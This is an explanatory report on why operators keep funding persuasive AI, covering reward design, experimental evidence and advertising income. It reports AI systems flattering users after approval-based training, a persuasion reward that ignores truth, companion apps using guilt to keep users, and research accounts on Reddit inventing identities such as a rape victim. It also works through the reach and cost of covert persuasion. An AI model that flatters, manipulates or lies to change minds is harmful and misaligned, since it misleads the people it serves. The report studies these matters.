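# Why operators keep rewarding and deploying persuasive AI after it fails

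## What persuasive AI is, who operates it and what counts as failure

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that influences what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them, whether or not anyone designed it to. Most of it now runs on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to hold a conversation. Examples include a texting bot that argues for a candidate, a shopping assistant that steers customers towards one brand, and a companion app that persuades a lonely user to stay another hour, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

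These systems do very well in controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that they were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. There is much less evidence of their success outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot slipped political arguments into ordinary use, but its users' political views barely changed. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

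Operators keep deploying persuasive AI despite its patchy record. A growing number of American campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", ran one of these campaigns. Why operators keep paying for these tools depends a good deal on who they are and what they hoped to get.

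### Who the operators are

An operator is the company, campaign, contractor or state body that decides what an AI system is rewarded for and whether it stays in use.

The companies behind chatbots and companion apps (chatbots that play a friend or partner) want people to come back, even if they have no opinion they want users to adopt. They track engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent, clicks, ratings and return visits. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they "monetize user engagement".

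Advertisers and sellers want people to buy something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that many companies have begun to place sponsored content inside AI chats or put AI sales agents on their websites. These operators have a fairly clear measure of success in whether a sale happens, but a sale doesn't show that the chat caused it.

Social media platforms mostly choose which messages people see rather than writing them. They practise engagement optimisation, which means adjusting a ranking system or model to raise measured engagement. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes a loop in which the feed shows content that matches a user's profile, the user's reactions refine the profile, and the next batch matches more closely. The same company can be several of these operators at once, as Meta is when it runs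 feeds, sells advertising and offers chatbots.

Political campaigns want votes, donations and information about what voters care about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that hold thousands of conversations at a time and record what each voter wants from a representative. A campaign can therefore benefit from a conversation that changes nobody's mind. Campaigns usually hire contractors for this, which can create an agency problem, a conflict of interest in which someone hired to act for another gains from doing something else. A contractor who charges by the message earns more by sending more messages, whether or not they win votes.

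States want to persuade a foreign or domestic public of their views, often without the public knowing that the state is the source. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that used a fake research centre, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operation's staff appear to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports on their work for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An agency problem can therefore arise inside a government as well.

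### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. A health chatbot persuades when it shows a smoker the risk figures, names their source and leaves the decision to the smoker. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. A companion app manipulates when it answers "goodnight" by saying how abandoned it will feel, because the message works through guilt.

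*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, whereas Simon uses it only for giving reasons. The broader sense suits a study of incentives better, since a sales figure or a shift in a poll looks the same whichever method produced it.

Philosophers do not agree on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. All three have trouble with ordinary cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, because the target usually sees what is going on. If every non-rational influence counts, then so do graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing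 up for a job interview. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out peer pressure, while defining it as pressure leaves out simple misdirection, though few defenders of the pressure view offer it as a complete account. People also disagree about some cases, such as a surgeon who says "90% survival" instead of "10% fatality" because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation.

Real conversations also mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body, and they concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". A chatbot that offers ten true facts, all supporting one side, is even harder to classify, and many persuasion experiments test something similar.

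How harm is defined affects what an operator can do without penalty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm requires that the person change a belief or behaviour in a way that harms them. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An operator whose manipulative chatbot changes nobody's beliefs or behaviour has still done process harm, but has probably not broken that ban.

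### How a model learns from a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process. Developers start by training the model on examples of good answers. Then they give it a prompt, let it write responses, score them, and update the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward signal is the score that this process trains the model to increase.

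Operators find it hard to measure much of what they care about. They may not learn whether advice helped someone until months later, if at all. So they use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a steady job and sell paintings. One response brings up savings and rent, and another calls the plan brave and brilliant. If users more often click thumbs-up on the flattering response, training on those clicks makes flattery more likely, and it can spread to questions about medicine or marriage. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that thumbs-up clicks had probably amplified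 a shift toward sycophancy.

A developer can also reward persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had one model play the prosecutor in historical London trials while another played the juror. After each of three rounds the juror model reported a probability of conviction, $\mu$. The prosecutor model's reward was

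$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the starting belief, $\mu_3$ the belief after the last round and $r_f$ a score for writing in the required format. If the juror model starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.7, the prosecutor model earns 0.6 plus the small format bonus. Truth does not appear in the formula. A sound argument and an invented fact earn the same reward if they move the juror equally far.

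### Three things that go by the same name

The prosecutor model is a case of training a model to persuade. Public discussion often lumps it together with two other things.

A model trained for engagement or approval can persuade as a side effect. After an update, GPT-4o validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, although OpenAI had not set out to make it change anyone's mind.

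Operators also use AI as a cheap copywriter for messages that people designed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a covert influence operation, a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. It centred on the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community with an Israeli street address and an index of national sovereignty that rated Russia favourably. Of 36 articles investigators sampled from its website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the site. They could decide whether to keep using it, but they had no say over what OpenAI rewarded it for.

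Many cases fall in between. An operator can use the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to tell a general model to persuade. Velez and colleagues did this, and many campaign bots probably work similarly.

These differences affect where an operator should look for the cause of a failure. If a model trained to persuade starts inventing facts, its training may well have rewarded the inventions, so the operator has to examine the reward. Retraining the model won't help if nobody reads the copywriter's posts, because the problem is distribution.

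### How anyone knows whether persuasion worked

Showing that a system changed minds requires knowing what its audience would have thought without it. A randomised experiment provides that comparison. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Another used an assistant instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary assistant and then had a single conversation devoted to the issue. Because assignment was random, the groups were alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant caused the difference.

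A conversation openly devoted to the issue is overt persuasion. Covert persuasion slips arguments into conversations about other things.

The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group does. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, that group chats with an AI about something non-political, so the effect is the difference between a persuasive chat and a neutral one. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group information cards that already leaned to one side. This is a tougher test because it measures what a conversation with the model adds to slanted reading, and the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

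Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations or percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average, so it shows how large a shift is compared with the usual differences between people. The overt conversation in the basic-income experiment moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves someone from the middle of the group to ahead of roughly 64% of it. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Support that goes from 40% to 61% has risen by 21 percentage points, which is the effect the same conversation had on a yes-or-no version of the question.

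Hackenburg and colleagues ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report how far the average moves. A ten-point rise can mislead readers, because everyone may agree slightly more without anyone switching from disagreement to agreement.

An operator who pays to reach a crowd should care most about the average effect on everyone targeted, including people the persuasion never reached. Two in five people assigned to the covert assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and Velez and colleagues rightly kept them in the average.

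Companies constantly run randomised experiments called A/B tests, in which they give users one of two versions of a product at random and compare the results. The measures OpenAI lists for its own tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. These don't measure what users believe or whether the advice was good, so a company could run careful experiments with them and still not learn whether its product had changed anyone's mind.

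### What counts as failure

Persuasion fails when the audience does not change its mind. OpenAI found that the Burke Institute's typical posts got few views, so they had hardly anyone to persuade.

Failure includes harm to people. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after months of intensive conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Legal filings summarised by the Centre for Future Generations describe his growing dependency and social withdrawal.

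Exposure means that outsiders discover the operation. OpenAI began with the institute's AI-written posts and worked back from them to the whole false front.

Different kinds of failure hurt different people. A failure to persuade costs the operator money, but the operator has to notice the failure before it can respond. Exposure does the most damage when the influence depends on secrecy. When the AI harms users, the operator suffers only if a court or regulator penalizes it or the harm brings bad publicity.

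So a system can fail its users while succeeding for its operator. Someone who drops their friends and spends every evening with a companion app raises the app's figures for time spent, messages sent and return visits. The GPT-4o update was a milder case. Before its release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response, launched the update, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

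## How far AI persuasion moves people in experiments and in ordinary use

Persuasive AI looked much more effective in laboratory studies than in the eight-week experiment with a covert assistant, so an operator who has read only the laboratory studies will expect far too much from it.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders and tried to give the humans every chance to do well. They collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of their four studies, each participant discussed a British policy proposal by text for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts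 had time to research and practise, and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

The AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were still more persuasive than the debaters and canvassers. In the first two studies, the models moved participants by 13.9 points out of 100, about 6 points more than the debaters did. The 19 canvassers, who had each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI.

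In the second study, the researchers looked for the reason. They gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also limited some versions of the AI to messages of roughly a debater's length and made them wait about a minute and a half before replying.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
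|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters performed equally well. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, describes this as helping the humans and handicapping the AI until the two matched. That is accurate, but the result also suggests that the AI's advantage came from its speed and length, since without them it was about as good as a well-trained person.

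The unrestricted AI used its extra words mostly to present evidence. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

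A persuasive advantage that comes from volume depends on people being willing to read all the text. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, but a voter who gets a 294-word text from a campaign while cooking dinner may well stop at the first line. Researchers who ran an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people warned that long, information-dense conversations may be the hardest thing to achieve in the real world, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*.

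### Pennies for Save the Children

The fourth study measured donations because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The study compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

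Linch thinks the study substantially overstates this result, because the sums are fractions of a pound. The firm's own record supports the objection. Between 2016 and 2023 it raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus is a much smaller decision. Much of the AI's lead also came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. The experiment does show that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, but not whether it could persuade them to donate £10 a month.

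In September 2026 the researchers went back to their participants. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The donation participants got a fresh £1 about four and a half months after their chat, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect on how much they gave.

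How much this fading matters depends on the operator. A charity that collects donations during the chat can tolerate it, but a campaign that talks to voters in spring needs the effect to last until November.

### Candidates, ballot measures and single messages

Most people have probably never thought hard about the policy proposals in these studies. They know much more about presidential candidates, and their views of candidates seem harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 election with an AI that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After three rounds of messages, support for the AI's candidate had risen by 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

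The AI was more persuasive with people who had opposed its candidate than with those who already supported that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points after about six minutes. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In their Massachusetts experiment, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. That experiment involved only about 500 people, according to Scientific American, but a large effect makes sense because few voters had party loyalties or years of news coverage to shape their views on psychedelics.

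Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's effect, because a rise of 3 points on a support scale needn't change any votes, and these participants gave their ratings soon after a conversation they had agreed to have. According to Nature Asia, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is hard to say how they would have reacted to the same messages on their own phones.

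Older studies give AI less credit. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, all of which compared a language model with human persuaders. Their twelve estimates averaged out at

$$g = 0.02,$$

where $g$ is the AI's lead over the humans in standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.048 to 0.093. It would be easy to read this as evidence that AI doesn't persuade anyone. In fact it means that AI and people persuaded about equally well.

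The twelve estimates varied much more than chance would explain, so their average is an incomplete summary. Some of the variation may come from the age of the models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and some of the studies they included used GPT-3, a model from 2020. The format probably matters too. Seven of the twelve estimates come from single written messages, none longer than 500 words and most under 200. A model limited to one short message can't use its main advantage, which is answering every objection immediately with another page of evidence. The older studies resemble the slowed-AI test in this respect, and they reached a similar result.

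After adjusting for the model and the subject, Hölbling and colleagues found that AI's advantage over humans was about half a standard deviation larger in conversations than in single messages. They rightly advise caution, because twelve estimates are too few to support that many adjustments. The earlier study of nearly 77,000 people provides better evidence. Simon reports that conversation in that study was 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages, depending on the model.

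### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Participants in all of these experiments agreed to discuss the subject. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, worried about less obvious persuasion. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, he imagines a chatbot telling someone who asks about dinner that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

Velez and colleagues built an assistant to test this kind of influence. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants used the assistant for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it before any persuasion began. The researchers then switched 1,422 of them to a version that covertly argued about basic income.

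The instructions allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, and only for a sentence or two. If someone asked about losing work to automation, it might mention basic income as one idea and add a reason to like or dislike it, but it was supposed to leave the subject out if someone asked for a pasta recipe. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it connects to jobs, money and technology, which people ask about anyway.

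The researchers expected nearly everyone in this group to come across it. Five weeks in, only a third had, so they changed the platform for all participants, adding an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. Exposure nearly doubled, to 60%. They estimated that reaching that level without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even then, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 44% of the group ever received an argument for the side the assistant was instructed to promote.

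After eight weeks, the covert assistant had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so there may have been no effect. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and by 21 percentage points on the yes-or-no version.

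Researchers often suspect that influence builds up with repeated exposure, and Gausen argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, drawing on work at the UK AI Security Institute, that it can. Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income in seven weekly surveys and did not detect an effect in any of them. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the subject went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further. These numbers are too small to show what would happen to someone who heard the same argument every day for a year.

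### How much of the gap is reach

A covert assistant can fail because its message never reaches people or because the message does little when it arrives. A simple formula separates these:

$$\text{average effect on everyone targeted} = \text{share reached} \times \text{average effect on those reached}$$

In this experiment the average effect on everyone was 0.034 and the share reached was 0.60. Rearranging gives

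$$\text{average effect on those reached} = \frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057.$$

The calculation assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned, which seems safe. Velez and colleagues also did a stricter calculation, counting people as reached only if the assistant argued its assigned side. Among those who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those reached was 0.068.

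Limited reach explains only part of the failure. One overt conversation had about ten times the covert effect of 0.034. If every participant had come across the subject and responded like those who did, the covert effect would have risen to 0.057, still less than a sixth of the overt effect.

In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. A remark in the middle of a conversation about rent gives someone little to think about and no reason to argue back.

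Timing also biases the comparison somewhat against covert persuasion. The researchers measured the overt effect as soon as the conversation ended, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who'd had an opening to raise the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall covert effect. This group wasn't randomly selected, so the number is only suggestive.

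A pilot from the same project makes fading a more plausible explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and by nine weeks it was 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero. The pilot also shows that the assistant could persuade people if someone made sure the subject came up.

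Nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the first when the covert effect turned out so small. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect of the basic-income conversation faded equally fast, it would fall from 0.36 to around 0.05. The covert effect would presumably have faded too, but the ten-to-one ratio was measured on the day of the survey and may not hold for long afterwards.

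### The dispute over real audiences

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that persuasion in the laboratory doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention, and Tadepalli suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Outside the laboratory, persuaders have to win attention from people who would rather be doing something else. In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters responded to the chatbots.

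If all of that 1.7% of voters had gone on to a full conversation and moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect across everyone targeted would, by the formula, have been 0.006 standard deviations, well below even the covert assistant's effect.

Tadepalli's other evidence comes mainly from AI-generated advertisements in the midterms and from covert influence operations with hardly any audience. It supports the claim that few people listen, but it is much weaker evidence about people who do spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot, because advertisements and unread posts don't give anyone that experience. Tadepalli therefore goes too far in judging the laboratory studies by the lack of visible results.

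Simon takes a milder position. He agrees that attention is hard to get and thinks that changing a view someone already holds is harder still, but he cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional campaign methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. People ignore human canvassers too. A chatbot that performs worse than it did in a laboratory can still be worth buying if it does better than the other things a campaign could buy with the same money. But an estimate like this depends heavily on how many people agree to talk, and a campaign that assumes 20% and gets 2% will pay far more per vote than it planned.

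Linch places present AI persuasion somewhere between the median person and the median professional, even though AI beat professional canvassers in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues. He gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world. He also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include getting attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole public takes for granted. By that definition, a brilliant debater whom nobody listens to is a poor persuader. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as skill, and the two sides could still agree about what happens in a 14-minute chat.

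But Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what current models can do. His main example is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to talk them out of it. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran GPT-4o accounts on the real forum without telling its users, and the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

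The 78th percentile reflects a rater's opinion and the 98th reflects users changing their minds, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the Zurich case is some evidence against the view that AI persuasion works only on paid volunteers. It also fits the argument about attention well, because people on that forum have asked others to argue with them. The chatbot's lying may matter more to operators, because ethics rules keep most researchers from testing a chatbot that invents a tragic past but don't bind a contractor working for a hostile state.

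The basic-income experiment suggests that a company running a popular assistant can still struggle to get people's attention for its subject, even if they use the assistant every day. Participants in the covert group had 92,308 sessions with the assistant, nearly all about something other than basic income. The company could raise its subject more often or argue harder, but people noticed even the restrained version. They rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them than the control group did, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This loss of goodwill did not measurably reduce the number of messages they sent during the study. Suspicion can also make an assistant less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which tested conversations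 about economic misconceptions, found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it has a political slant.

### What one field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested one issue, which they chose to make persuasion easy. Only 0.04% of conversations on their platform concerned abortion and 0.3% concerned immigration, so an assistant instructed to argue about either would have had far fewer opportunities to do so. They expect smaller effects on subjects like these, where opinions are also firmer. Commerce could be quite different, because someone who asks which running shoes to buy has already raised the subject, and a sponsored recommendation would fit naturally into the reply.

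The participants were unusual as well. They earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. They were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters overall. The consent form also told them that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made some of them wary. The choice of participants can matter a lot even for overt persuasion. When the researchers tried a similar conversation about basic income on people from a paid survey site, those people moved by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 in the main experiment.

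Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant they trust. The researchers also tested only one style of covert prompt, on models not specially trained to persuade. A determined company could add that training, have the assistant draw on slanted sources, or tilt its answers to the left or right across hundreds of subjects instead of pushing a single policy. Velez and colleagues accept that such methods might work better, but they point out that a broad tilt would show up in many answers, where outside auditors could find it by asking the same questions repeatedly.

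### What an operator could reasonably infer

A charity or shop that already has people in a text chat has good reason to try AI, because it could expect the AI to do at least as well as its own staff. If it collects the money on the spot, the effect doesn't need to last. It should still run a trial with real prices, because nobody knows how much of a 21-pence result would hold when the request is for £36.50.

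A business that wants a leaflet or a product description should expect much less. Hölbling and colleagues' results suggest that a language model will write about as persuasively as a person, so the reason to use the model is that it's cheaper and faster.

Campaigns have the most to lose from taking a laboratory figure literally. Suppose a consultant tells a candidate that one conversation shifts opinion by 21 percentage points, and the campaign texts 100,000 voters. If 1.7% reply, the campaign has 1,700 conversations and changes 357 minds, not the 21,000 the candidate might expect. Even this assumes that every reply becomes a full discussion and that voters are as easy to persuade about the candidate as they were about basic income. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't, and some of the 357 would change back before polling day.

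A covert prompt like the one Velez and colleagues used would probably move very few people, and might move none. But it is only a paragraph of instructions, which a company or government that controls a widely used assistant can add for almost nothing and apply to every user at once. If it shifted 50 million users by one percentage point, that would be 500,000 people. An operator that expected that much, cared about a close election and didn't mind annoying some customers could still decide to go ahead despite the disappointing result.

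## How operators earn money from persuasion and attention

An operator can keep a chatbot that persuades hardly anyone, because the operator's customers may be paying for something else. Subscribers pay to keep using the chatbot, and most advertisers pay for views or clicks. Commission on sales comes closest to paying for persuasion.

### What the customer pays for

ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's low-cost subscription, costs $8 a month in the United States whether the subscriber uses it twice or every night. Each answer uses computing power that the company pays for, so under a flat fee the heaviest users are the least profitable. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) concludes that a subscription company's ideal customer gets the most value from the least use. That holds for customers who are certain to renew, but people tend to cancel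 subscriptions they have stopped using, so the company still wants its chatbot to become a habit.

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI at first sold most ChatGPT ads by the thousand views, so it earned money whenever an ad appeared. In May 2026 it added payment per click, as it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Since August it has also offered to show ads to people whose clicks are more likely to lead to a sale, but AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers still pay per click. The trade site thekeyword.co describes a pilot in which advertisers pay only when someone signs up or buys, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

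Suppose a mattress company buys 1,000 clicks at $5 each. OpenAI receives $5,000 whether 40 people buy a mattress or nobody does. The company may stop advertising if nobody buys, so OpenAI eventually needs the ads to work, or at least needs advertisers to think they do. In August 2026, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing. Days later, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), OpenAI announced that its advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year.

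Under a commission, a shop pays the operator part of the price of each sale made through the chat. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, describes how OpenAI and Google have built checkouts into their chatbots, so that users can ask about a product and buy it without leaving the conversation. Commission gives an operator a strong reason to influence which product the customer chooses. If one $100 pair of shoes pays 10% and another pays 4%, the operator earns $6 more when the customer picks the first. It earns the same $10 if the customer had already decided to buy that pair before opening the chat.

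Companion apps earn money in several of these ways. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Three carried ads (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai), and five of the six sold premium extras. A companion app makes more money if it can persuade its users not to leave.

| Source of income | What the operator gets paid for | Income if nobody changes their mind |
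|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Another month of access | The full fee |
| Ads sold by views | An ad appearing on the screen | The full price |
| Ads sold by clicks | Someone opening the ad | The full price of each click |
| Commission, or ads sold by completed purchases | A sale | Only sales that would have happened anyway |
| Companion extras | Features and continued access | Whatever attached users spend |

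### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". The company began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, starting with logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans. More expensive plans had no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan could turn the ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

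ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI reported that it had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August and that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By 24 September, advertisers in 63 countries could buy ChatGPT ads (Rijo, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, 2026). In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put annualized advertising revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping period (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

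These figures are run rates, which estimate a year's revenue from a short period. Friar warned that the $3 billion was based on a single peak day, Cyber Monday, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), so OpenAI took in about $8 million that day. The earlier $2 billion is a safer guide to revenue in an ordinary week.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. The company's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The $2 billion from advertising would be around 4% of that, if OpenAI calculates the two figures in similar ways. Meta, by comparison, got 99% of its 2024 revenue from advertising. But OpenAI's total had barely moved in two months, while its advertising revenue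 had doubled since August. Advertising is an obvious place for staff to look for short-term revenue, which the company now wants them to concentrate on instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

OpenAI published its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), before the first ad ran. Ads are labeled, appear below ChatGPT's answers and must not influence them. Advertisers don't see conversations. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from anyone it believed to be under 18. It also promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

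OpenAI matches ads to the topic under discussion, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. A person planning a potluck may get advice on casseroles with an ad for an enchilada kit underneath. OpenAI's rule is that advertising must not affect the advice.

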